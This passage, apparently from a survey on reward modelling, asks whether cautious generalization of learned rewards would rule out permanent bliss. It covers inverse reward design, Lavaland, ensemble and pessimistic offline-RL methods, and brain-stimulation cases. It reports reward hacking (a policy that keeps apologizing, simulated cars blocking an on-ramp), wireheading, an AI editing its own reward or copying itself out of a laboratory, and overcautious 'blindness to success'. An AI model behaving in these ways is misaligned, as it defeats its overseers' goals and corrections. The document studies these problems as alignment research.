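# Cautious generalization of learned reward functions, and whether it would rule out permanent bliss

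## Learned rewards, unfamiliar states and the case of permanent bliss

A reward model is a function, learned from human judgements or behaviour, that scores situations or outputs by how much people would want them. Developers train such models because nobody can write down everything people want, but most people can tell which of two things they prefer. An AI system then learns to act in ways that earn a high score. The judgements behind the score cover a limited range of situations, and a capable system will eventually encounter, or consider bringing about, situations outside that range. Cautious generalization means scoring those situations below the model's best estimate, by a larger margin when there is less evidence.

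This caution is easy to defend when the unfamiliar situation is a disaster that the learned reward function happens to rate highly, but it is harder to judge when the situation might be very good. Permanent bliss, a lasting and medically safe state of intense happiness, is a hard case because people plainly like being happy, but no human has lived in that state.

### From human choices to a score

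Reward models are used in reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. A state is the situation the system faces, an action is what it does there, and a policy sets the probability of each action in each state. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) treats a language model's prompt as the state and its response as the action. The true reward is what people actually want. The AI optimizes a stand-in called the proxy reward, which can be written or learned, and a reward model is a learned proxy.

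The usual training data are pairwise comparisons. Annotators see one prompt with two responses and mark the better response. Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset of feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries. Asked who the president of South Africa was, one language model answered "Jacob Zuma"; another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the annotator preferred the second answer. The annotator supplied no number. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, gets numbers out of such choices by assuming that each response has a hidden score *r* and that only the difference between two scores affects the choice:

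$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, applied to differences in reward.

Suppose that 100 people choose between an evening with friends and an evening alone, and 73 choose the evening with friends. The scores that make this result most probable differ by ln(73/27), or about 1. Scores of 101 and 100 fit the data as well as scores of 1 and 0, because the formula contains only the difference. A reward model's raw score therefore doesn't measure how good something is in absolute terms.

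If we add a third option, C, that nobody compared with either evening, its score doesn't affect the probability of the 100 choices, so the data place no limit on it. A real reward model still produces a score for C. The model is usually a pretrained language model that outputs a single number, which it computes from features that C shares with A and B. You can't tell from the number alone that no comparison supports it.

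Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) proved in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that where human preferences fit the Bradley-Terry formula, training recovers them for the kinds of pairs that the dataset compares. The proof does not cover other pairs. They also measured the effect of a fairly ordinary mismatch between training and test data. They trained four reward models, each on 10,000 pairs from a different public dataset, and tested them all on one of those datasets, a set of general instruction-following comparisons. The model trained on matching data ranked 82% of the test pairs correctly. Two models trained on data that emphasize safety ranked 74% and 75% correctly, and the fourth ranked 78%. Another reward model supplied the test labels, and the datasets also differed in how widely they separated good responses from bad ones, so the mismatch does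 not explain the whole gap. All four datasets consist of text that people could read and compare, so they differ from one another much less than permanent bliss differs from its nearest training data.

### Noise and missing data

Twenty-seven of the 100 people in the example preferred to stay in. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions that preference labels are not ground truth, since annotators judge under time pressure and within a culture, and two reasonable people may disagree. Such disagreement is noise that a larger survey does not remove. With 10,000 people, the split might well stay at 73 to 27, but the margin of error would fall from about nine percentage points either way to below one.

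Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing data, so more data could reduce it. The score of option C is uncertain in this sense. The two kinds of uncertainty can look alike in a model's output. A model may predict a preference of 50% because a thousand people split evenly or because it has no relevant data, and only the lack of data is a reason for caution about unfamiliar states. Neither term covers systematic errors in the labels. Annotators may prefer a confident-sounding answer even when it is wrong, and collecting more labels from them will only reduce the model's uncertainty without correcting the error.

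### Why optimization leads away from the data

Once developers have a reward model, they use it to get high-scoring outputs from a policy. They can train the policy by reinforcement learning or, more simply, use best-of-*n* sampling, in which the policy generates *n* responses and the system returns the one with the highest score. Both methods use the score to select outputs, and a reward model that accurately described past choices can do badly at this.

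Part of the problem is statistical. If a thousand actions are equally good, and a proxy scores each with a random error that has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, the top-scoring action has an expected error of about +3.2. A maximizing policy takes that action, even though the proxy is right on average. Liu and colleagues argue along these lines that the utility people lose depends on the error at the particular outputs that optimization selects, so average accuracy over the recorded comparisons is a poor guide to that loss. Errors also tend to be larger where data are sparse, so the largest overestimates are likely to lie there.

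As optimization raises the policy's proxy score, the policy starts to produce responses that are out of distribution, meaning they were rare or absent in the preference data used to train the reward model. For *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, identical except for the random seeds of their pretraining and fine-tuning. On held-out comparisons of summaries, the largest models had nearly the same accuracy, averaging 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet when two models from different pretraining runs each scored the same 16 summaries, they gave their highest scores to different summaries more than half the time. Training a policy against one of the models lowered the agreement among them further. These results show that reward models can perform equally well on familiar data and still give quite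 different scores elsewhere. They don't show which model was closer to human opinion, because the judges were themselves reward models.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes one case in which a reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy began to apologize persistently, and the training run collapsed. Researchers call it overoptimization when more optimization lowers the true reward like this.

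Developers can notice a flood of apologies and retrain the system, but *Reward Function Design* points out that some plans leave no such opportunity. Innovative plans are out of distribution almost by definition, and the real reward corrects a mistaken estimate only after the system has carried out the plan. The essay's examples of plans for which correction comes too late are an AI copying itself out of a laboratory and an AI editing its own reward function. Correction would also come too late for an irreversible change to human minds.

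### What permanent bliss stipulates

Suppose that an AI could put people into a state of intense happiness that does no bodily harm, never fades and never ends. Side effects, tolerance and withdrawal are good reasons to refuse most real drugs, but they would not apply here. The remaining questions are whether people would want this state and how a reward model could predict whether they would.

Permanent bliss resembles existing data in being pleasant. People report liking pleasure and, other things being equal, choose the more pleasant option. Its permanence, its intensity and the end of striving do not resemble existing data. Liu and colleagues note that in a model that adds up weighted features, comparisons can fix a feature's weight only if the feature changes the gap between two scores. Every experience that people have compared came to an end, so the weight on permanence could be anything.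 Intensity does vary in the data, but over a limited range, so scoring happiness beyond that range means extrapolating a trend. A person in unbroken bliss may also have no reason to pursue anything, whereas everything known about what people want comes from people who went on wanting things.

The closest human evidence comes from brain electrodes. Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?*, an extract from a 2018 book by the science writer Lone Frank, describes a 33-year-old German man whose doctors had implanted electrodes in his reward system to treat severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety. The neurologist Matthis Synofzik tried settings from 1 to 5 volts and asked him for ratings on a ten-point scale.

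| Setting | Happiness | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 volt | about 2 | 8 |
| 2 volts | 3 | 6 |
| 4 volts | 10 | none |
| 5 volts | "fantastic but a bit too much" | 7 |

The patient's anxiety returned when the voltage rose from 4 to 5, although the first three rows alone would have suggested that 5 volts would be at least as good as 4. One patient, tested briefly, is weak evidence about happiness in general, but the case shows that a trend in reported well-being can fail just outside the range where it was observed.

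Frank also recounts a longer and grimmer case, reported in 1986, of a woman who had an electrode implanted to treat chronic pain. She found the stimulation pleasurable and kept it near full power, sometimes for whole days, over two years. She neglected her family and her hygiene, her heart rhythm was disturbed, and she developed an open sore on the finger she used to work the control. Her case cannot stand in for permanent bliss, because it fails the stipulation that the bliss be safe and because compulsive use is not the same as happiness. It does explain why many people recoil from the idea.

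### Bliss and wireheading

Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, trace the word "wireheading" to 1950s experiments in which researchers used electrodes to stimulate rats' pleasure centres. In writing on AI, the word usually means a machine tampering with its own reward signal. Wireheading humans means producing the signal of satisfaction directly in their brains instead of giving them the life they want.

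Whether permanent bliss counts as wireheading depends mostly on the last six words of that definition. An AI that induced permanent bliss might do exactly what a wireheading AI would do to the brain. If people want the state for its own sake, and would still want it if they fully understood it, the AI has not substituted a signal for the thing itself, but it has if they want achievement, company or contact with reality. Calling permanent bliss wireheading from the outset therefore assumes an answer to the question of what people want.

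Asking people afterwards would not settle it either. Everitt and Hutter imagine a drug, "hedonium", that makes people happy and likely to approve of anything. A supervisor on the drug would approve of having been given it, so the approval would be worthless as evidence. Reports from people in permanent bliss might be worthless for the same reason.

### Two ways to be wrong

An AI deciding whether to pursue an unfamiliar state can choose a bad one because its reward model overrates it. Everitt and Hutter cite a scenario by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in which one happy experience repeats everywhere until the heat death of the universe. A model that had learned only that happiness is good would score this scenario very highly, but most people find it repulsive because it lacks variety and growth. The AI can also avoid a good state because no data cover it, as a simulated agent does when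 it steers around an unfamiliar pot of gold.

Synofzik faced a smaller version of this choice. The patient settled on 3 volts, then came back the next day and asked to be a "little happier". Synofzik refused. He and his colleagues later wrote that raising happiness this way was not necessarily unethical, but that the problem was the lack of evidence of benefit, particularly at such a cost. The patient soon stopped coming to his check-ups, and nobody knows whether the refusal was good for him.

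A stronger penalty for uncertainty makes a system less likely to pursue a bad state by mistake, but more likely to refuse a good one. A permanent state imposed by mistake can't be undone, whereas people can in principle reverse a refusal later. They may never do so, because a system that avoids everything unfamiliar also avoids collecting the data that would show its caution to be unnecessary.

### Four methods and the evidence for them

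Researchers have developed four main kinds of method for making a learned score, or the behaviour that depends on it, more cautious. Inverse reward design treats the reward function a designer wrote as evidence of what the designer wanted in the situations they had in mind, and allows for several possible true rewards in all other situations. Ensemble methods train several reward models separately and lower the score wherever the models disagree. Pessimism comes from offline reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from a fixed record without new trials. It values each option near the low end of the range consistent with that record. Regularization toward a reference policy leaves the score unchanged and penalizes the AI for departing from a trusted pattern of behaviour.

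Nobody can directly test how these methods would treat permanent bliss or whether they would be right. The state does not exist, a trial of permanence would never end, and the treatment itself might shape participants' judgments of it. The evidence is therefore indirect, and each kind has limits. In simulated worlds, experimenters define the true reward and can check the agent against it, but these worlds are very simple. Proofs apply wherever their assumptions hold, and those assumptions often concern coverage, meaning how well the training data represent the states and actions a policy would reach. Language-model experiments can use real human preferences, though a larger reward model often replaces people as the final judge. Production training shows what developers rely on at full scale, but many things change at once. Only a thought experiment addresses permanent bliss itself, and its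 result depends on the numbers and premises its author chooses.

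## Gridworld simulations of inverse reward design

A gridworld is a simulated map of squares on which an agent moves one square at a time. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) used gridworlds to test a way of planning when the designer of a reward function has overlooked something. In their example, an engineer, Alice, builds a robot that should drive to a target. She expects dirt paths and grass lawns, and writes a reward function that rewards short routes and penalises driving on grass. Later the robot comes to a patch of lava. Her function has no penalty for lava, so a robot that takes it literally drives straight through.

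### Reading a reward function as evidence

Alice tried out her reward function on maps without lava. Adding a heavy lava penalty would not have changed the driving on those maps, so the missing penalty is no sign that she considers lava harmless. Inverse reward design assumes only that designers tend to write proxy rewards that lead to truly good behaviour in the environment they had in mind. It uses the proxy and that environment to infer which true rewards are plausible.

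The formal version needs a few symbols. A trajectory $\xi$ is the robot's path through a map. Its features $\phi(\xi)$ count what the path contains, such as steps and grass squares, and its reward is $w^\top\phi(\xi)$, meaning each count multiplied by a weight and then added up. Alice chooses proxy weights $\tilde w$ for the training environment $\tilde M$. The true weights are $w^*$, which nobody has written down. A robot that follows $\tilde w$ in $\tilde M$ produces trajectories with average feature counts $\tilde\phi$. The probability that Alice writes a given proxy is then

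$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, w^{*\top}\tilde\phi\right)$$

The product $w^{*\top}\tilde\phi$ is the true value of the behaviour that the proxy causes in training. The number $\beta$ sets how good a designer Alice is. When $\beta$ is zero, she picks a proxy at random, and the larger $\beta$ is, the more reliably she picks one that produces the best behaviour.

Bayes' rule turns this observation model round and gives a posterior, the probability of each set of true weights $w$ once the proxy is known:

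$$P(w^* = w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, w^{\top}\tilde\phi\right)}{\tilde Z(w)}\,P(w), \qquad \tilde Z(w) = \int \exp\left(\beta\, w^{\top}\tilde\phi'\right) d\tilde w'$$

Here $P(w)$ is the prior probability of $w$, before anyone has seen the proxy. The normalizing constant $\tilde Z(w)$ runs over every proxy $\tilde w'$ Alice could have written, each with its own feature counts $\tilde\phi'$, and adds up how good the resulting behaviour would have been if $w$ were true.

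A small calculation shows what the constant does. Suppose each step has a reward of −1, $\beta$ is 1, and the training map offers two routes to the target: eight steps on dirt, or six steps of which two are on grass. Alice could write a proxy that avoids grass or one that ignores it, and she writes the first. Beforehand, true grass weights of −5 and 0 per square are equally likely. The robot's route contains no grass, so its value is −8 under either weight. The numerator is therefore the same for both, and only the constant differs. If the true weight is −5, the shortcut is worth −16, and Alice would almost certainly have written the proxy that avoids grass. If the true weight is 0, the shortcut is worth −6, and she would have written that proxy only 12% of the time. The posterior probability that the weight is −5 is about 89%.

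The robot's route also contains no lava, but neither does any other route on the training map. The lava weight multiplies zero in the numerator and in every term of the normalizing constant, so lava weights of −10, 0 and +10 that start out equally likely stay equally likely. Dividing by the constant thus distinguishes terrain that Alice avoided from terrain that no route on the map crosses.

Nobody can compute the constant exactly in a realistic problem, because each possible proxy requires the robot to solve a planning problem of its own and there may be infinitely many proxies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. The first draws a limited sample of weight vectors, plans for each, and sums the results. They found that it helped to include the candidate $w$ itself in the sum. The second adds up over trajectories instead of proxies:

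$$Z(w) = \left(\int_\xi \exp\left(w^\top\phi(\xi)\right)d\xi\right)^{\beta}$$

This form comes from inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers a reward from demonstrations. In effect, the robot computes how it would drive under Alice's proxy in the training environment, then updates as if it had observed an expert drive that way $\beta$ times. A larger $\beta$ represents more confidence in Alice as a designer.

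### From a posterior to a plan

Suppose the straight route to the target on a new map takes six steps, one of them across lava, and a detour over dirt takes eight.

| Lava weight | Straight route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −16 | −8 |
| 0 | −6 | −8 |
| +10 | +4 | −8 |
| Average | −6 | −8 |
| Worst case | −16 | −8 |

A robot that maximizes average reward crosses the lava. Because the reward is a weighted sum, averaging a route's reward over the three possible weights is the same as using the average weight, which is zero. The robot therefore drives as it would if it were certain that lava is harmless, so inferring the uncertainty makes no difference.

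Risk-averse planning takes uncertainty about the reward into account. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues sample a set of weight vectors from the posterior and choose the trajectory with the highest worst-case reward across them, which here is the detour. Similarly, researchers who train several reward models for a language model sometimes use the lowest score, and offline reinforcement learning has a related method, the lower confidence bound.

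The minimum can apply to a whole trajectory or to each step separately. Suppose a route crosses one square of lava and one of ice, and the sample contains two reward functions, one with −10 for lava and +10 for ice, the other with the signs reversed. The whole route totals 0 under either function, so the worst case is 0. Step by step, the worst case is −10 for lava under the first function and −10 for ice under the second, for a total of −20. The per-step rule is more pessimistic because it combines penalties that don't appear together in either function. It was nevertheless much more robust in a preliminary comparison, and the choice between the two rules made more difference than anything else the experimenters varied. Their explanation is that a limited sample is likely to include some function that penalizes lava, but less likely to include one that penalizes every bad terrain at once.

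### The reference point

Worst-case planning has a further difficulty. Reward scores have no natural zero, so adding an arbitrary constant to one reward function's scores can reverse the robot's decision. Suppose one sampled reward function scores option A at 5 and option B at 3, and a second scores them at 1 and 2. The worst scores are 1 for A and 2 for B, so the robot picks B. If 10 is added to both scores under the second function, B still beats A by the same margin under that function, but the worst scores become 5 for A and 3 for B, so the robot picks A. Averaging does not have this problem, and neither does the posterior, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove is unaffected when every feature count in training shifts by a constant.

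The remedy is to choose a reference point and shift each sampled reward function so that the reference point scores zero. If B is the reference point in the example, A scores +2 under one function and −1 under the other. Its worst score is below zero, so the robot picks B. If A is the reference point, B scores −2 and +1, and the robot picks A. The robot picks the reference point unless some alternative beats it under every sampled reward function, so whoever sets the reference point decides what the robot does when it is unsure.

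Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three choices of reference point. With the initial state, the robot tends to stay where it is when its reward estimates vary widely. With the average feature counts from training, it falls back on behaviour similar to what it would have done in training. The third choice compares each trajectory with all the others available under the same reward function, by subtracting the logarithm of a normalizing constant. The training feature counts worked best. The researchers attribute this to the test maps being much like the training map, so that the robot could usually find a familiar sort of route, and they expect the right choice to depend on the situation.

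### What happened in Lavaland

The main experiment used a gridworld called Lavaland, which has target, dirt, grass and lava squares. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. The experiment had four conditions.

Two of the experiments gave the robot convenient features. In the side-effects condition, it had an indicator for each terrain, including lava, but no lava appeared in training. In the reward-hacking condition, it had two sensors that agreed throughout training. On the test map, the first sensor read lava as grass and the second read it as the target, so a robot that literally optimized a proxy reward based on the second sensor might head for the lava. A robot that runs the inference finds that a reward based on the first sensor would explain the training behaviour equally well, and worst-case planning sends it to the target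 that both sensors recognize.

In the other two conditions the terrain was latent. Instead of an indicator for the terrain, the robot observed 50 numbers for each square, drawn at random from a distribution that depended on the terrain. The simulated designer intended rewards of +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, but did not account for lava. In one condition, a linear regression fitted to 1,000 samples of these three terrains predicted the reward from the raw numbers. In the other, a classifier labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, and the label determined the reward.

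The experimenters recorded the share of runs in which the robot entered at least one lava square. Inverse reward design with risk-averse planning reduced that share, compared with a literal robot, in both conditions with terrain indicators, and essentially the same was true with raw observations. Every method did worse with classifier labels. The classifier has no label for lava, so it assigns each lava square a familiar one, and there is a fair chance that it labels at least one square as a target. The inference is also harder, because it must find a linear reward over the raw numbers that reproduces behaviour planned over the labels, and determine how uncertain that reward is. This kind of caution seems to depend on a representation in which new things still look different from familiar ones.

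Lavaland is a convincing test of the mechanism. The robots in each comparison face the same kinds of map with the same proxies and differ in how they interpret the reward, so the experimenters can attribute the drop in lava entries to the interpretation. But the experiment cannot show that avoiding the unfamiliar is a good policy, because the experimenters made every unfamiliar square harmful. A robot that never left its starting square would have scored perfectly, since the measure was lava entries. The experimenters also did not study mistakes made by real designers, and in the first two conditions they drew the proxy at random.

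### Lava and gold

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge the main drawback, which is that a risk-averse robot avoids potentially good things, "like a giant pot of gold", as well as bad things like lava. The posterior can't help, because if neither appeared in training, the value of gold is as uncertain as the value of lava. In the table above, if the unfamiliar square is really worth −10, the robot scores 8 points less by crossing it than by taking the detour. If the square is really worth +10, the robot scores 12 points more by crossing it. Worst-case planning takes the detour either way, and would do so however large the possible gain.

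The robot needs information beyond the proxy reward to distinguish lava from gold. The designer could supply it through the prior. If most unfamiliar terrain is dangerous, the prior should make negative weights more likely than positive ones, and then even a robot that averages over the possible rewards may avoid it. The robot could also ask the designer, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected such follow-up questions to be the key to using the posterior well.

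"Inverse Reward Design" lists other weaknesses. The posterior can only include reward functions to which the prior gives some weight. If the robot perceived terrain only as red, green and blue colour values, probably no weighted sum of the three would come close to what Alice wants, and worst-case planning over a set of wrong functions offers no particular protection. The observation model also treats Alice's errors as random, although designers may make the same mistake repeatedly.

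Anca Dragan, a co-author of *Inverse Reward Design* who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, has applied the lava example to human happiness. In her talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Dragan (2024) described a reward model that learns to favour happiness as users experience it. Later, new science makes it possible to build "rosy-eyed glasses" that make the world seem wonderful when it is not. No such glasses existed in training, so the reward model never learned that people would object to them. Dragan added that people might want them, which leaves open whether the glasses are bad, like lava, or good, like gold. She also described features that get a positive weight because they are good in small amounts, although the training data contain no evidence about large amounts. In her view, keeping a full distribution over reward functions helps with both problems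 but does nothing about systematically biased feedback.

### Asking the designer

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) turned reward design into a series of questions. In its example, Alice is designing a reward function for a program that buys plane tickets. She wants cheap flights but would pay 5 dollars extra to avoid a layover and 3 dollars extra to avoid flying overnight. She adjusts the reward function until the program picks the right flight in training, a nonstop one for 7 dollars, and never notices that the function leaves out her preference about overnight flights. Ordinary inverse reward design infers from this only that the 7-dollar flight was the best one available, not how she would rank the flights she turned down.

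In the active version, Alice chooses which she prefers from a small set of reward functions. She might be given two functions that both ignore layovers, one that would buy a 6-dollar overnight flight and another that would buy an 8-dollar daytime flight. Both purchases are worse than the 7-dollar flight, but choosing the second function shows that she minds flying overnight. The program selects the question with the highest expected information gain, which is how unpredictable her answer is, minus the part of that unpredictability that comes from Alice being unsure herself.

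Mindermann and colleagues measured regret, the reward lost in new environments compared with the best possible behaviour, in two tasks. One was a flight-shopping task with 100 flights, and the other was a 10-by-10 gridworld called Chilly World, where the agent should approach hot objects and avoid cold ones. Small questions gave lower regret than full inverse reward design after as few as five answers, even when the program chose the questions at random. Questions chosen to be informative lowered regret further. The answers came from a simulated designer who followed the formula that the inference assumed, with the same value of $\beta$, and real people would fit that formula less closely.

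This method does not solve the lava problem, because it plans with the average of the posterior and so discards its remaining uncertainty, as described above. Mindermann and colleagues also acknowledge that they cannot infer the weight of a feature that is absent from the training environment, because no question set in that environment can have two sides that differ in lava.

*Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) addressed both points. The robot groups the environments it meets in use into batches and asks questions about each batch before starting the next, so the questions can cover new features as they appear. Meanwhile, a risk-averse planner chooses routes either by taking the worst of 10 or 100 sampled rewards at each step or by subtracting the variance of the sampled rewards from their average.

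In one experiment on 12-by-12 grids, each new batch introduced features absent from earlier ones. The robot reached optimal performance after about 40 inferences, where an inference is one update from one answer about one environment. With every feature present from the start, it had needed at most 30. While the robot was still uncertain, the risk-averse planner kept to very safe routes and earned much less reward than the averaging planner. The gap closed at about the time the averaging planner became optimal, because little uncertainty remained by then. The risk-averse planner seems to have gained nothing in average reward, but its results were more predictable.

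Liampas calls the overcautious behaviour "blindness to success" and describes an extreme form of it. With a large enough penalty on variance, a robot might choose an action it is certain will do harm over a useful action whose reward is uncertain. A planner that considers the worst case instead of penalizing variance would still count the certain harm against the first action.

The simulated human in these tests knew the true reward function and could always say which behaviour it favoured. Liampas points out that a real person does not know it. A person can at least look at pictures of what would happen on an unfamiliar terrain, but the method is less useful when nobody can judge the unfamiliar thing in advance.

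### Richer environments

*Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration* (Ellis, Wigness and colleagues, 2021) tests a related method in a more realistic simulator, with a ground robot in a three-dimensional village with grass, asphalt and mud. The robot learns a distribution over the value of each terrain from a few human demonstrations. If the distribution for a terrain is close to flat, the robot assigns that terrain the lowest value allowed; otherwise it uses the average. It avoided the dangerous terrain completely in two of three test scenarios, and in all three it spent less time there than the methods it was compared with. The safety measure assumes that the unseen terrain is bad, so this experiment could not have detected a missed pot of gold either. It did track the length of the route, which shows how much distance the detours add.

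Inverse reward design assumes that the proxy works well in the environment the designer wrote it for. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, used simulators of traffic, pandemic policy and insulin dosing in which it does not. In the traffic simulator, the proxy rewards a high average speed, and the controlled cars learn to block an on-ramp so that nobody else can join the highway. Inverse reward design would treat the blocked ramp as evidence of what the designer wanted. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead collect comparisons between behaviour learned from the proxy and that of a reference policy, and use them to learn a correction to the proxy that preferentially lowers the reward of rejected behaviour. Their method matched or beat every alternative they tried in all four test environments, again with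 simulated answers.

Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, go further and argue that there may be no single true reward to infer. They imagine a robot facing two switches, one leading to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one, and a supervisor who has mixed them up. No reward can both look right to the supervisor and make the robot press the correct switch. This holds only if the reward is for pressing a switch, since a reward for reaching the safe state would look right to the supervisor and still work. The example does show that inverse reward design assumes designers understand the training environment.

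*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) is the closest thing to a recent large test of worst-case planning over rewards, although it does not use inverse reward design. Liu, Sun and Zheng assume that the true reward has a given correlation with the proxy on the states and actions that a reference policy visits. They then train a new policy to do as well as possible under the worst reward function that meets this condition. The condition sets no limit on rewards where the reference policy never goes, so the worst-case reward there can be arbitrarily low, as if the lava weight in the earlier example could take any value down to minus infinity.

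Liu, Sun and Zheng tested this in the traffic, pandemic and insulin simulators, in a gridworld where an agent waters tomatoes, and on a language-model task. Their method achieved better worst-case reward than one that penalizes departures from the reference policy, and it remained competitive on the true reward. The method optimizes worst-case reward, so the result on true reward is more informative. It shows that the extra caution gave up little true reward compared with a method that was already cautious. When a policy reached states that the reference policy had never visited, they left those trajectories out of the worst-case score and reported separately how often this happened. The score therefore measures caution only on trajectories that stayed within states the reference policy had visited. In the pandemic and insulin simulators their detector found no unfamiliar states, and they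 suspect it may have missed rare ones. In Lavaland, by contrast, the experimenters had added the lava themselves and knew where it was.

To limit overcaution, the simulations also used only reward functions that are weighted sums of known features. This keeps the worst case realistic, but the advantage shrank when the true reward depended on features missing from training.

Results from one simulator may not carry over to another. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) shares the abbreviation IRD but covers different methods, which design a reward function over repeated rounds. It compares 30 design choices in robot simulators and finds that many have small or inconclusive effects on new tasks. This is a reason to doubt details that rest on Lavaland alone, such as the success of training behaviour as a reference point. In a study with two human participants, *A Bird's-Eye View*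 also found that the resulting rewards could lead robots to score highly through unnatural or even harmful movements.

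## Proofs and simulated tests of pessimism in offline reinforcement learning

Offline reinforcement learning trains an agent on a fixed record of past behaviour, such as hospital charts or logs of human driving. Each entry lists a state, the action someone took there, the reward that followed and the next state. Developers use such records when letting an untrained agent experiment would be slow, expensive or dangerous. The agent therefore cannot try out an action that looks promising. The robot in Lavaland had no evidence about lava, but an offline record often contains a few trials of an unusual action, so the agent can adjust its caution to the amount of evidence.

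### Why a maximizer picks the actions it overestimates

*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) starts with the simplest case, one state and a list of actions. If each reward has random noise with a standard deviation of 1, the average over *N* trials has an error with a standard deviation of 1/√*N*. The typical error is 0.01 for an action with 10,000 trials and 1 for an action with a single trial. As with the thousand equally good actions in the first section, an agent that takes the highest estimate tends to pick an action whose estimate is too high by chance, and here the largest overestimates usually belong to actions with few trials. Jin and colleagues call this a spurious correlation, because the agent's choice and the error in its estimate both depend on the same data.

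Suppose a familiar action has a true average reward of 1 and has been tried 10,000 times, while 100 novel actions each have a true average reward of 0 and have been tried four times. If a single reward has a standard deviation of 5, the best-looking novel action will have an observed average of about 6.3, and an agent that maximizes observed average reward will choose it.

The problem is worse in tasks with many steps. The estimated value of an action includes the estimated value of the state it leads to, so one lucky result late in a task can raise the estimated value of every earlier action that leads there.

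### The pessimistic value update

The remedy is to subtract a penalty large enough to cover the likely error in each estimate. The result is a lower confidence bound, a number that the true value exceeds with high probability. Jin and colleagues build it into an algorithm that starts at the last step of a task and works backwards. For each state *s* and action *a* at step *h*, it computes

$$\hat Q_h(s,a) = \hat r_h(s,a) + \hat{\mathbb{E}}\left[\hat V_{h+1}(s')\right] - \Gamma_h(s,a), \qquad \hat V_h(s) = \max_a \hat Q_h(s,a)$$

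The first term is the estimated reward, the second is the estimated value of the next state *s′*, and Γ is the penalty. The value of the next state includes its own penalties, so a familiar action that leads to unfamiliar states also gets a lower score. The algorithm assumes that every reward lies between 0 and 1 and raises any negative score to zero.

In a one-step problem with no limits on reward, a common penalty is two standard errors. If a single reward again has a standard deviation of 5, the penalty after *n* trials is 2 × 5/√*n*.

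| Action | Average reward | Trials | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 1 | 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Novel | 3 | 4 | 5 | −2 |
| Novel | 3 | 100 | 1 | 2 |

The agent rejects the novel action with four trials and prefers it with 100. If the average stays at 3, the agent switches at 23 trials. An agent with this kind of caution can therefore distinguish gold from lava once it has enough data, but an offline agent with four trials cannot collect the 19 more it needs. Jin and colleagues point out that agents that can experiment often use the same quantity with its sign reversed, as a bonus for trying whatever they know least about.

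A penalty of two standard errors is also too small when there are many actions to choose from. With the 100 worthless actions above, the chance that at least one still scores higher than the familiar action is about 60%. Doubling the penalty cuts that chance to less than 0.1%, but the good novel action then needs 83 trials instead of 23. The theorem below also needs a larger penalty, because its penalty must cover the error for every state, action and step at once.

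### Guarantees and coverage

With such a penalty, Jin and colleagues prove that the learned policy falls short of the best policy π* by at most

$$2\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)\right]$$

which is twice the total penalty that the best policy would collect along its own path of *H* steps. The reasoning is short. A pessimistic score never exceeds the true value, so the learned policy is at least as good as its score. The learned policy has the highest score, so its score is at least that of the best policy. The best policy's score is too low by at most two penalties per step, one for a possible underestimate and one for the subtraction itself.

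The sum contains no penalties for other paths, so the data can be thin almost everywhere, provided they cover what the best policy would do. If they do, and if rewards and transitions are linear in known features, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√*K* for *K* recorded runs. Jin and colleagues also prove that in this linear setting no method can do much better on the hardest problems. This is a worst-case result, so a bolder method might still do better in a world where unfamiliar things were usually good.

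A common measure of coverage is the largest ratio between how often the best policy visits a state-action pair and how often that pair appears in the data. If the best policy spends 10% of its time in a state that makes up 0.1% of the data, the ratio there is 100. If the state never appears, the ratio is infinite. Steier (2025) notes in the survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* that consistent improvement is then impossible without further assumptions. If the best plan for humanity included permanent bliss, the ratio would be infinite, and the theorem would not guarantee that a pessimistic agent comes anywhere close to that plan. It could still guarantee that the agent does about as well as the best plan the data cover.

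Jin and colleagues assume that the data come from the environment in which the agent will act, and that the recorded rewards are the true ones. Rewards from a reward model do not meet the second condition, because they are estimates.

### Rewards learned from comparisons

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, extend the theory to learned rewards. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features and that human choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula. Their method finds the weights that best explain the comparisons and draws a region around them that very probably contains the true weights. The region is narrow where the comparisons tested a feature well and wide where they did not. A policy's score is the lowest value that any weights in the region give it:

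$$\hat J(\pi) = (\phi_\pi - v)^\top\hat\theta \;-\; f\,\left\lVert(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1/2}(\phi_\pi - v)\right\rVert$$

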